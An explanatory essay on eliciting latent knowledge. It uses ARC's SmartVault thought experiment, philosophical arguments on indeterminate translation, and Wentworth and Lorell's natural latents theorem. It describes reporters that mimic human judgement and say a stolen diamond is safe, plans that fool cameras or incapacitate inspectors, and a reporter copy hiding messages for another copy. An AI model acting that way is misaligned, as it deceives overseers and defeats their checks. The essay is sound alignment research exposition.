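# Translating Between an AI Model's Concepts and Human Concepts When They May Not Be Shared

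## Why does what an AI model knows need translating into human concepts?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The problem arises because developers don't specify which concepts a neural network should use. They choose a task, such as predicting the next frames of a video, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the predictions are accurate. The trained network represents the world with whatever variables happened to lower its error. The set of concepts or variables that a mind or model uses to represent the world is its *ontology*. If the model's ontology differs from ours, an honest answer requires translating from its concepts into ours.

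Some researchers expect an AI model's concepts to overlap a good deal with human ones, because some concepts fit the world better than others. If they are right, many of the model's concepts have human counterparts to translate into. A thought experiment about a diamond is the easiest way to start assessing how much that would help.

### The SmartVault

The thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. It describes a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond, a camera and many sensors and actuators. The actuators combine in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so the owner trains an AI system to run them. The system's main part is the *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions,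 and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good the outcome looks in predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through possible action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage is rated best.

The problem arises when the search is good enough to find action sequences in which the diamond leaves the building but the camera still appears to show it, because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The predicted footage for such a plan looks just like the footage for a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so both get the same rating and the vault may execute either.

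More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system is already in a bad position. A person who walks in to check is effectively one more sensor, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

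Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information already. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, its calculation must account for the tampering somewhere. People also don't need to follow the details of the plan to understand that the diamond is gone. A truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" would be enough for them to reject the plan.

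ARC did not formally define "knows," but it saw a strong case that a network knows a fact when the network's computation contains a feature that reliably varies with the fact and the network predicts better because of that feature. The word does not imply awareness here. ARC considered only concrete questions with unambiguous answers and set borderline cases aside.

### One diamond, two sets of variables

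A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Trees are latents, since the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree. Atoms are also latents, as is the location of a diamond for someone who must infer it from a video.

To have something definite to reason about, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each keep their latents in a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. For a toy vault with four variables, the product might be

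P(robbery, tampering, diamond, picture) = P(robbery) × P(tampering | robbery) × P(diamond | robbery) × P(picture | diamond, tampering)

where the upright bar means "given". Once some variables have known values, the net yields probabilities for the others, a step that goes by the name of inference. A picture of a diamond raises the probability that the diamond is there and also, slightly, the probability that someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and reads off the rest of the video. The human sees the whole video and the actions, and works back to what must have happened.

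No real network is this tidy. ARC used Bayes nets anyway because a method for getting honest answers should at least work in a simple case, and ARC expected a messier predictor to make honest answers harder to get, if anything.

Suppose the human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translation is still simple, even though the two nets divide up the world differently. We can find the position that holds the diamond and set the human's variable to the option that covers that position. In symbols, h = f(v₁, v₂, v₃, …), where h is the human's location variable and the v's are the predictor's position variables.

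The example is easy largely because "diamond" is already one of the values the predictor's variables can take. If the variables recorded only the kind of atom at each position, f would first have to pick out the diamond, say by looking for carbon atoms that each bond to four others. If the predictor tracked only quantum fields, f would have to find the atoms before it could find the diamond. Nobody has shown that a suitable f must exist, as Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so one could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. But they have no precise account of what the resulting function should do.

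An AI might think about the physical world in terms of atoms, where people think in terms of solid objects. This is the usual example of a mismatch, though ARC thought a deep mismatch of this kind was not very likely. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, making long-range forecasts from principles of sociology without referring to what any individual believes or wants. ARC worried most about a case messier than either of these, in which a person would not recognise the AI's internal workings as abstractions at all.

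### Two reporters with the same answers

The *reporter* is the component that learns to answer human questions from the predictor's internal states. It could be a second output on the same network, reusing the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label what happened and adjust the reporter until its answers match the labels.

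Two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* gets its answer by applying functions like f to the predictor's own picture of the situation. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and answers with whatever a person who saw them would believe.

If a robber takes the diamond in full view of the camera, the predictor's position variables place the diamond in the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is not in the room. The human simulator gives the same answer because a person watching the footage would believe it. When there is no theft, both answer that the diamond is there. They agree throughout the training set because it contains only cases that people judge correctly, where what a person would believe is true. Both reporters therefore have zero training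 error, and the data doesn't push gradient descent towards either one. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces those mistakes.

The answers differ when a plan involves tampering with the camera. The position variables still place the diamond outside the building, so the direct translator reports it missing. The human simulator reports it safe, because the footage would convince a person that it was. A search relying on the human simulator would therefore again favour plans that fool people. Christiano and colleagues then examined a series of more elaborate training strategies, and for each found a conceivable case in which it might still produce a bad reporter.

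*Ontology identification* is the part of ELK that involves finding how human concepts correspond to the predictor's variables. ARC distinguished it from a second difficulty, which is that a predictor might contain learning or planning processes with opaque models of their own. In 2021, ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Earlier versions of the problem

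The problem is older than the SmartVault and began as a question about goals. The first write-up ARC knew of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Suppose the agent then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. The new model may contain no reference to atoms, and the agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a method, which he described as ad hoc, for carrying goals over between small models.

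Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated explanatory article, illustrates the difficulty with a machine that has unlimited computing power and is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Chemistry defines diamond precisely, as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. But the builder may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and may not know how to find them inside the machine's model even if chemistry's description of them is final. The second problem is the one that matters for ELK. Suppose the machine searches through all programs up to a certain size for those that best predict its webcam. The builder can interpret the winning program's output, a forecast of webcam data, but has no general way to get from the program's inner workings to the number of diamonds in the world. Asking the machine to see pictures of diamonds wouldn't work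 either, because it could do that by seizing control of the webcam.

Forcing the machine to use human concepts does not make the plan work. The Arbital entry describes an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms, so that the instruction to count carbon always makes sense. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it settles on the simplest explanation it can consider, which is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer.

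*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that human values depend on latent variables, the parts of a person's model of the world that they can't observe directly. People want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy, even though they will mostly never learn which is the case. An AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings may therefore conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news rather than prevented. To do better, it needs to know which variables in its own model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the human model. It presumably has one for "tree", since examining one tree allows even an alien mind to predict things about others, but it probably has none for "ghost".

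Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. They applied it to modern machine learning, where the predictor is trained by gradient descent, and narrowed it to simple questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the central difficulty as learning a mapping between the AI's picture of the world and the human one.

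### The natural abstraction hypothesis

LessWrong's copy of the entry *ontology identification* outlines one hope for solving the diamond puzzle. The machine would have to describe the world in a rich causal language of objects, causes and categories. The description that best predicts the data might then already include diamond as a natural category (number 803,844 in the example), and the builder would only have to look through the list to find it.

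Wentworth has a more general version. He observes that, in everyday practice, abstraction means summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it. A gear contains an immense number of atoms, but only one number matters to the rest of the gearbox, the gear's angle of rotation. One can often choose the chunks so that the summaries have far fewer dimensions than the world they summarise, and science could hardly work as it does otherwise. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world has low-dimensional summaries which many kinds of mind will learn, and that most human concepts are such summaries.

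This claim has three parts that could fail separately: the world has such summaries, human concepts are among them, and different learning systems converge on the same ones. The first two have to be settled by observation, while the third is partly a question for mathematical proof. The angle of a gear is a convincing example, but a concept like justice may depend so much on human evolution and culture that a different kind of mind would have no use for it.

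If the hypothesis holds for "diamond", the function f could be short, because the predictor would already have a variable, or a small group of them, that tracks the diamond, and the reporter would only have to read it. A *translation target* is a concept like this, present in both ontologies, so that a translation can be based on it.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two reasons for optimism that AI models and humans share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already identified nearly all the candidate meanings, and today's neural networks appear to contain many human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely converge on the same concepts by default, but they note that such practical evidence doesn't guarantee it. The ARC researchers were warier in 2021. They saw some structure in large language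 models that people could recognise and a lot that they could not, and they thought models might become less comprehensible as they passed human abilities.

The first question for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is therefore whether the AI model and humans share the concepts that matter. Good predictions can't settle this, because two models can agree on every observation and explain it with entirely different latent variables. Settling it requires either a theorem about when a latent variable in one model must be recoverable from another, or measurements on actual networks.

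Even if the target exists, training may not use it, because the human simulator gets a perfect score without it. A predictor that has to forecast human behaviour may also contain a variable for what a person *believes* about the diamond, and a reporter that reads this variable will look honest in every case that people can check.

The remaining concepts are those that humans and the model don't share. In one of ARC's examples, an attack on the vault exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, and corrupts computer memory under conditions that look harmless. People can understand that the diamond is gone without understanding how it was taken, and that may be enough for guarding a diamond. It is less clear what to require of a reporter when the outcome, and not just the method, has no short description in human terms.

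## What would make a translation between two sets of concepts correct?

Even if the predictor and the person in the SmartVault agree perfectly about what the camera will show, this doesn't settle which of the predictor's variables mean "diamond". Suppose the diamond is in the vault on 90% of days, and the camera always shows it when it is there. On half the days when it is missing, a thief has left a convincing fake. The camera then shows a diamond on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of days. A model with variables for diamonds and fakes can calculate this. A cruder model has neither variable and just assigns a probability of 0.95 to the camera showing a diamond. The two models make the same prediction every day, but nothing in the cruder one corresponds to "diamond".

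### Rival theories and rival dictionaries

Richer footage might separate these two models, for instance if fakes tend to fall over later in the day. But the difficulty is general. *Underdetermination in Science* gives the example of someone who finds the balcony door open. They can't tell from this alone whether they forgot to close it, the wind blew it open or someone else opened it, because each would explain the open door. Philosophers call this *contrastive underdetermination*, where the evidence for a theory may support its rivals too (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

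The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that rival theories could survive even if we had all possible evidence. His argument, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that no statement can be tested alone. A prediction follows from a theory together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the laboratory. When the prediction fails, a scientist can keep any part of the theory by changing something else, and different changes lead to different theories that fit the same evidence.

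*Evolution of Quine's Thinking* (Adeel 2015) discusses an example in which Quine swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new version contradicts the old one because it makes electrons heavier than molecules. But neither word appears in descriptions of what people observe, so the predictions stay the same. Quine came to regard such a pair as one theory in two wordings, and swapping the words back is enough to translate between them. He counted two theories as real rivals if nobody could turn one into the other term by term. Two theories that make the same predictions may therefore be very easy to translate between, or may have no word-for-word translation.

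Quine also had an argument about translation. He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". When the linguist tries the word out, the speaker agrees to it if there is a rabbit and rejects it if there is only an owl, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". A second linguist translates it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit both translations. Pointing to an ear and then to a foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, would not settle which is right, because the expression that one linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

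A broader version of the argument covers whole theories. Two linguists who accept the same physics could attribute different theories to the speaker, both of which fit everything the speaker says about observations. Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary underdetermination, since evidence doesn't single out one theory of trees and tables either, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about them. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature fixes the facts about trees but still leaves the linguists free to choose between their two translations. He concluded that no fact makes one translation right rather than the other.

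This conclusion does not carry over directly to neural networks. Quine allowed the linguist to use only the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree as evidence. Developers can also record a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, and change them to see what happens. Two dictionaries that fit all of a network's outputs may therefore not both fit its inner workings.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is also harmless. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, either of which works if used consistently. A reporter that took "diamond" to mean "undetached diamond part" would still raise the alarm exactly when the diamond left the vault. For ELK, the choice between translations matters only when they give different answers about whether the diamond is there.

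### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, made the puzzle more threatening. He argued that even if a theory passes every test we can set, there are many ways of linking its words to things in the world that make it come out true. Something similar can happen when people train a reporter:

1. People label a set of cases, such as "the diamond is in the vault in case 1" and "the diamond is not in the vault in case 2".
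2. The predictor has some internal state in each case. A dictionary entry for "the diamond is in the vault" picks out the states in which the sentence counts as true.
3. If the predictor's state is different in every case, at least one entry makes all the labels true. It simply picks out the states from the cases that people labelled "yes".
4. Training only checks whether the reporter's answers match the labels, so it can't separate the intended entry from any other that matches.
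5. If people mislabel a case, training favours the made-to-measure entry over the intended one, just as it favours the human simulator.

With N possible states, there are 2ᴺ possible dictionary entries for "the diamond is in the vault", one for each choice of which states count. Labels for n of the states leave 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ entries open, so ten states with six labels leave 16. A reporter could therefore use a fixed dictionary to look up every answer in the predictor's state and still be useless as a source of knowledge. Ordinary databases have the same problem. *The Computer's View of Semantics*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that the designer of a database of facts has an intended interpretation of its symbols, but the computer has only the statements.

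The argument proves only that unwanted dictionaries exist. An entry that just lists the training cases would fail on new ones, so developers could catch it by testing on labelled cases held out of training. Step 3 also fails if the predictor is in the same state in two cases with different labels, because no entry can then match both. The dangerous dictionaries are the systematic ones. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" might pick out every state that leads to footage a person would find convincing. Such a dictionary amounts to a human simulator, and it would pass the test because people can only label cases they can judge.

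The problem can arise even when an AI and humans share the same concepts. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assumed that an AI and its developers use exactly the same variables and that the training feedback contains no mistakes. They proved that training may still produce a system that imitates its evaluator if the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems and the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside training.

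### What could rule out the wrong dictionaries?

The philosopher David Lewis asked how we could use the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he means, believes and desires. One of his six constraints on an interpretation is that it should assign simple and uniform meanings to Karl's sentences. Later, in reply to Putnam, Lewis argued that some things are more natural candidates than others for a word to refer to. The natural abstraction hypothesis could be read as a proposal about which candidates are more natural.

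Simplicity rules out dictionaries that list cases one by one, but Christiano and colleagues found that it can also favour the human simulator. The length of a human simulator depends only on how complicated the human picture of the world is. A direct translator has to bridge the gap between that picture and the predictor's, and this gap can grow. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fields, the translator may have to go through atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can count the people in it. If the gap is large enough, the direct translator is longer than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admitted that physics has only so many layers, but they thought that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

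A correct translation should also preserve causal role. A theft removes the diamond, and the missing diamond changes what a working camera shows, so whatever the dictionary pairs with "diamond" should have matching causes and effects in the predictor's picture. This would exclude a variable for what people believe about the diamond, since tampering with the camera changes their beliefs without moving the diamond. Still, structure alone can't always identify a thing. An unlabeled diagram of the solar system could pass for an old-fashioned diagram of an atom. A network also needn't compute things in the order they happen, because it can infer a past theft from a present clue.

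Human beliefs about causes may be wrong, too. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the researchers would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use miasma to explain. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should not attribute the illness to miasma. Matching concepts by their causal role gives sensible answers in both cases, but the human idea of miasma is too vague to settle many others.

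A more demanding test intervenes on the predictor. People could ask the reporter for the smallest change to the predictor's state that would switch the reporter's answer from "the diamond is in the vault" to "the diamond is gone" without changing the predicted footage. They would then make the change and question a fresh copy of the reporter that has no record of the request. A direct translator would report the diamond missing. A human simulator would go by the footage and report it safe, and people would catch the mistake because they chose the scenario.

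This test has weaknesses. The first copy of the reporter might encode a message in the altered state to guide the second copy's answers. If the predictor spreads the concept across most of the network, there may be no small change to make. The altered state may also be unlike any the predictor reaches on its own, so the predictor's behaviour there would be weak evidence about ordinary cases. Combining several tests would rule out more wrong dictionaries. Christiano and colleagues thought that a full definition of the checks needed to choose between interpretations would be a plausible solution to ELK, but they didn't have such a definition.

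### When does a model know better?

To show that a training method fails, one has to show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing a better one. Christiano and colleagues use a short test for this: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They also give a longer list of conditions for saying that a model which gave answer A knew that A′ was better:

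- The question is clearly about something in the real world, Z, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by more than any uncertainty about it.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It would also answer correctly where people can judge Z, if that improved its score.
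- Z matters to the model's task, so that different outputs would have been best if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with Z, and the model scores better because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the model's output score much better than it would have if A had been the better answer.

If a predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has inferred that a thief will leave a fake, it plausibly meets all seven conditions. The crude model that always gives the picture a probability of 0.95 does not meet them, because nothing in it varies with the diamond.

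Christiano and colleagues offered the list as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition. A model might know something without meeting every condition, and they had no way to test whether an arbitrary network meets them. They also didn't define what counts as a "feature". If any function of the activations counts, so does a dictionary entry built to fit. Requiring the feature to improve the model's score helps, but that means comparing the model with a hypothetical one in which the feature doesn't vary with Z, and they didn't specify how to construct the hypothetical model. They left the final decision to human judgement and didn't expect a formal definition until someone had solved the problem.

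### Three kinds of mismatch

Honesty is easier to define when both sides share their variables. For Friedl and colleagues, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the AI considers no other value more probable:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here, o is what the AI has observed, and the probabilities come from its own model of the world. The definition doesn't apply if that model doesn't contain Y, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what honesty would mean in that case. Whether a correct translation can fill the gap depends on how the two ontologies differ.

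If an AI describes the physical world in finer detail than people do, a correct translation works out facts about objects from facts about their parts, as with the diamond's position. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should normally say yes, even though it may not represent the chair as a single lasting object. The answer depends on why the chair looks the same. If someone has replaced it with a lookalike, it would be plainly false to say that the chair has just been standing there.

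A translation of this kind should exist wherever the finer description determines the answer, which it may not do in borderline cases, such as whether an object that an AI builds from scratch counts as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues expected this kind of mismatch to be relatively easy to handle if it occurred at all. Scientists can often work out how new structures make up familiar ones, and a suitable preference for some reporters over others might be enough to identify the right translation.

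An AI might instead use a higher-level theory that leaves out what people care about. Suppose it predicts from social trends that 60% of a town's residents will move away. Many combinations of individual wishes fit this forecast, so no function of the forecast can definitely answer whether one resident, Alice, wants to leave. A correct translation could give at most a probability. If nothing in the AI's computation varies with Alice's wishes, the AI has no hidden knowledge of them to elicit. But Christiano and colleagues note that such an AI should be good at predicting what individual people say. A reporter could use those predictions to produce answers that sound right, which is how a human simulator works.

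Christiano and colleagues worried most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours. The AI's beliefs about the world might be mixed with its rules of thumb for thinking, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy of parts and wholes. Their main concern was models that reflect the world usefully but that people have no language to describe. Christiano and colleagues suspected that optimistic stories about how familiar an AI's thinking will be showed a lack of imagination, though they still found the stories plausible.

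Even in the messy case, some function maps the predictor's states to the right answers, provided that the states differ whenever the answers do, because one could pair each state with its answer. But there may be no such function that is short enough to find, or that people could recognise as correct. Christiano and colleagues thought the worst case would be one in which identifying the human concept takes more complexity than the predictor itself contains. A reporter could then easily make up the structure that people were hoping to find.

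## When is a concept guaranteed to be translatable between two minds?

Wentworth and Lorell have proved that, for one class of concepts, a translation must exist even if the other mind's ontology is unfamiliar. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. In the SmartVault, Alice would be the person asking about the diamond and Bob would be the predictor. Alice wants to be sure that one of her latents is a function of Bob's latents, whatever those are, meaning that anyone who knew the state of Bob's latents could in principle work out the value of hers.

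Translation couldn't be guaranteed if Bob could have any model at all, so Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions. First, Alice and Bob divide some of what they observe into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first and second halves of a video. Second, they give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Third, each agent's latents explain the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latents.

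### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M:

P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | M = m) = P(X₁ = x₁ | M = m) × P(X₂ = x₂ | M = m) for all values x₁, x₂ and m

Suppose someone rolls a loaded die many times without knowing its bias. The early rolls help predict the later ones, because a run of sixes suggests that the die favours sixes. Someone who already knew the exact bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them. This independence between rolls, given the bias, only has to hold within the agent's own model.

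A latent R is *redundant* if either observable alone is enough to determine it. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can tell from any small patch in a picture of the bicycle.

A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. A latent can have one property without the other. The die's bias mediates between two single rolls but isn't redundant over them, since one roll doesn't reveal it. A variable that always has the same value is redundant, but it mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are already independent.

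### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. Roughly, X₁ and X₂ each contain R, and M accounts for everything they have in common, so M must contain R too.

To prove this for variables with finitely many values, take any value m that M can have and any value r that R can have. Let p be the probability that R = r given that M = m. Since R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), R = r exactly when both functions give r. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M = m, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, and

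p = P(f₁(X₁) = r | M = m) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | M = m) = p × p

The only solutions are p = 0 and p = 1, so given m, each possible value of R is either certain or impossible. The probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value is certain, and m therefore determines R.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with Bayes-net diagrams. They attach one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂. M then mediates between two copies of the same variable, which is possible only if M determines R. Their version also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

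For Alice and Bob, R belongs to Alice's model and M to Bob's, so the proof requires them to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice can give Bob her functions f₁ and f₂. Because he assigns X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities as she does, he will also be certain that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). R is then redundant in his model as well, and the proof still holds.

### Natural latents and the guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it. Bob's latents are mediators by assumption, so they determine Alice's latent, which guarantees that her latent can be translated into his.

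A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, meaning that any other mediator contains at least as much information. It is the largest redundant latent as well, because a mediator determines every redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over X₁ and X₂, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable with different labels.

Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and she has the guarantee, her latent must be natural. The guarantee has to hold for any mediating latent Bob chooses. He could choose X₁ itself, which always mediates because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and a redundant latent that mediates is natural.

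The converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, she could choose a variable that never changes, which is trivially a function of anything Bob uses. But the guarantee itself needs only redundancy on Alice's side. This matters for eliciting latent knowledge, where the questions are often narrow. For the theorem to apply to "Is the diamond in the room?", the answer has to be recoverable from each of two observables, and the predictor's latents have to mediate. The answer doesn't have to capture everything the observables have in common.

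### An example with three coin tosses

Suppose two newspapers both print the result of the same coin toss, S. The first also prints the result of a second toss, A, and the other prints the result of a third, B. The tosses are fair and independent, and each result is 0 or 1. The observables are

X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B)

There are eight equally likely outcomes, and the joint probabilities are as follows, with S as the first digit of each observable:

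| | X₂ = 00 | X₂ = 01 | X₂ = 10 | X₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 00** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 01** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 10** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X₁ = 11** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The newspapers are not independent. Each prints 00 with probability 1/4, so under independence both would print 00 with probability 1/16, but the table gives 1/8. Given S = 0, each newspaper prints 00 with probability 1/2 and both do so with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. The other cases work the same way, so S mediates between them. Either newspaper alone reveals S, so S is also redundant and therefore natural.

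Now suppose Alice uses the pair (S, A) as her latent. It mediates because it is X₁. But Bob may use S alone, which predicts the newspapers equally well. If he does, A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given his latent, so no translation can recover it. Alice's latent fails the redundancy condition because the second newspaper doesn't report A. If Bob used (S, B) instead, the two agents would still agree on every prediction, but their latents would have only S in common.

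Bob's latent could also store S across two bits, A and C, where C is 0 if S and A are equal and 1 if they differ. Together these bits determine X₁, so they mediate, and the theorem implies that they determine S. Indeed, S equals A if C = 0 and the opposite of A if C = 1. But given only one of the bits, S is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so someone who examined Bob's variables one at a time would conclude that he had no concept of S. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latents together determine Alice's, but not that any single variable of his corresponds to hers.

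### When does a natural latent exist?

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. If N is an exact natural latent of X₁ and X₂, then N = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so the observables must obey a deterministic constraint: the two functions always give the same value. Mediation also requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given that value. Conversely, if two functions f₁ and f₂ meet both conditions, their shared value is an exact natural latent.

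In the table for the newspapers, the nonzero probabilities form two blocks, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

A small change can destroy this structure. Suppose the second newspaper misprints S once in a million issues, independently of everything else. Every zero in the table becomes a tiny positive number, and the two blocks merge. Only a constant can now be determined with certainty from either newspaper alone. A constant can't mediate between the newspapers, because they still nearly always agree about S. So no exact natural latent exists, even though the change makes no practical difference.

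The realistic examples are therefore approximate. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but still hold a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates from different chunks almost always nearly agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, the detailed states of two chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent given the temperature. These two properties make temperature approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

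Part of a system's state can also be an approximate natural latent between two times. Suppose this part almost certainly stays the same over a long period, while the rest gets mixed so thoroughly that its starting point no longer matters. Then both the initial and the final state reveal the part that stays the same, and given that part, they have almost nothing else in common.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to form concepts that carry over to new theories. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory has latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents over them will be functions of the new theory's latents. This would help with some of de Blanc's ontological crises. For example, his temperature-keeping agent could still find temperature in its quantum model if the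 model met these conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition that allows a natural latent to contain random noise nobody could recover from the observables. In the newspaper example, S together with an unrelated private coin toss would qualify. Bob has no reason to know the result of the toss, so that part of Alice's latent isn't guaranteed to be translatable. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that the looser definition makes little difference in the exact case, because whenever a noisy natural latent exists, the block label is a natural latent without noise. Extending this result to approximate natural latents was much harder. The 2025 proof contained an invalid step that its authors couldn't repair, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

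### Does the theorem cover the diamond?

Whether the guarantee applies to "the diamond is in the vault" depends on the observables. Suppose that X₁ is a picture of the display case in the morning, X₂ is a picture in the evening, and nothing moves during the day. As in the earlier example, the case may hold a real diamond, a convincing fake or nothing. The natural latent over the pictures is whether the case *appears* to hold a diamond, because either picture shows this and, once it is known, neither picture gives any further information about the other. But neither picture shows whether the diamond is real, and Bob could predict both perfectly with appearance as his only latent, so Alice has no guarantee that the concept she cares about is translatable.

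More revealing observables would help. If X₁ and X₂ were the results of a jeweller's tests in the morning and the evening, either result would settle whether the diamond was there. If Bob's latents mediated between the tests, they would then have to determine whether the diamond was there too. Nobody would need to run the tests, because Alice and Bob only have to agree on the probabilities of the results. Bob could investigate the vault in other ways, and Alice could translate his conclusion without looking at the case.

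Christiano and colleagues, however, were worried about plans that could corrupt any test. With such plans, "the diamond is there" is not an exact function of the test results, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be translated. Alice could instead choose the actual contents of the case at two different times as her observables. But she and Bob would then need to agree on the probabilities of those contents, and a predictor trained to match camera footage may not agree with her on them.

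The assumption that Bob's latents mediate is easier to satisfy than it may sound. If a network predicts the evening footage from the morning footage, and all the information has to pass through one layer, then fixing that layer's activations fixes the prediction, whatever the morning footage was. Under the network's own model, the full set of activations therefore mediates between morning and evening, so any concept that is redundant over the two must be a function of those activations. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems like this to represent natural latents quite often if the layer is narrow, because a natural latent is the least that a mediator can contain. They base this expectation on an intuition about which representations are efficient and did not prove it.

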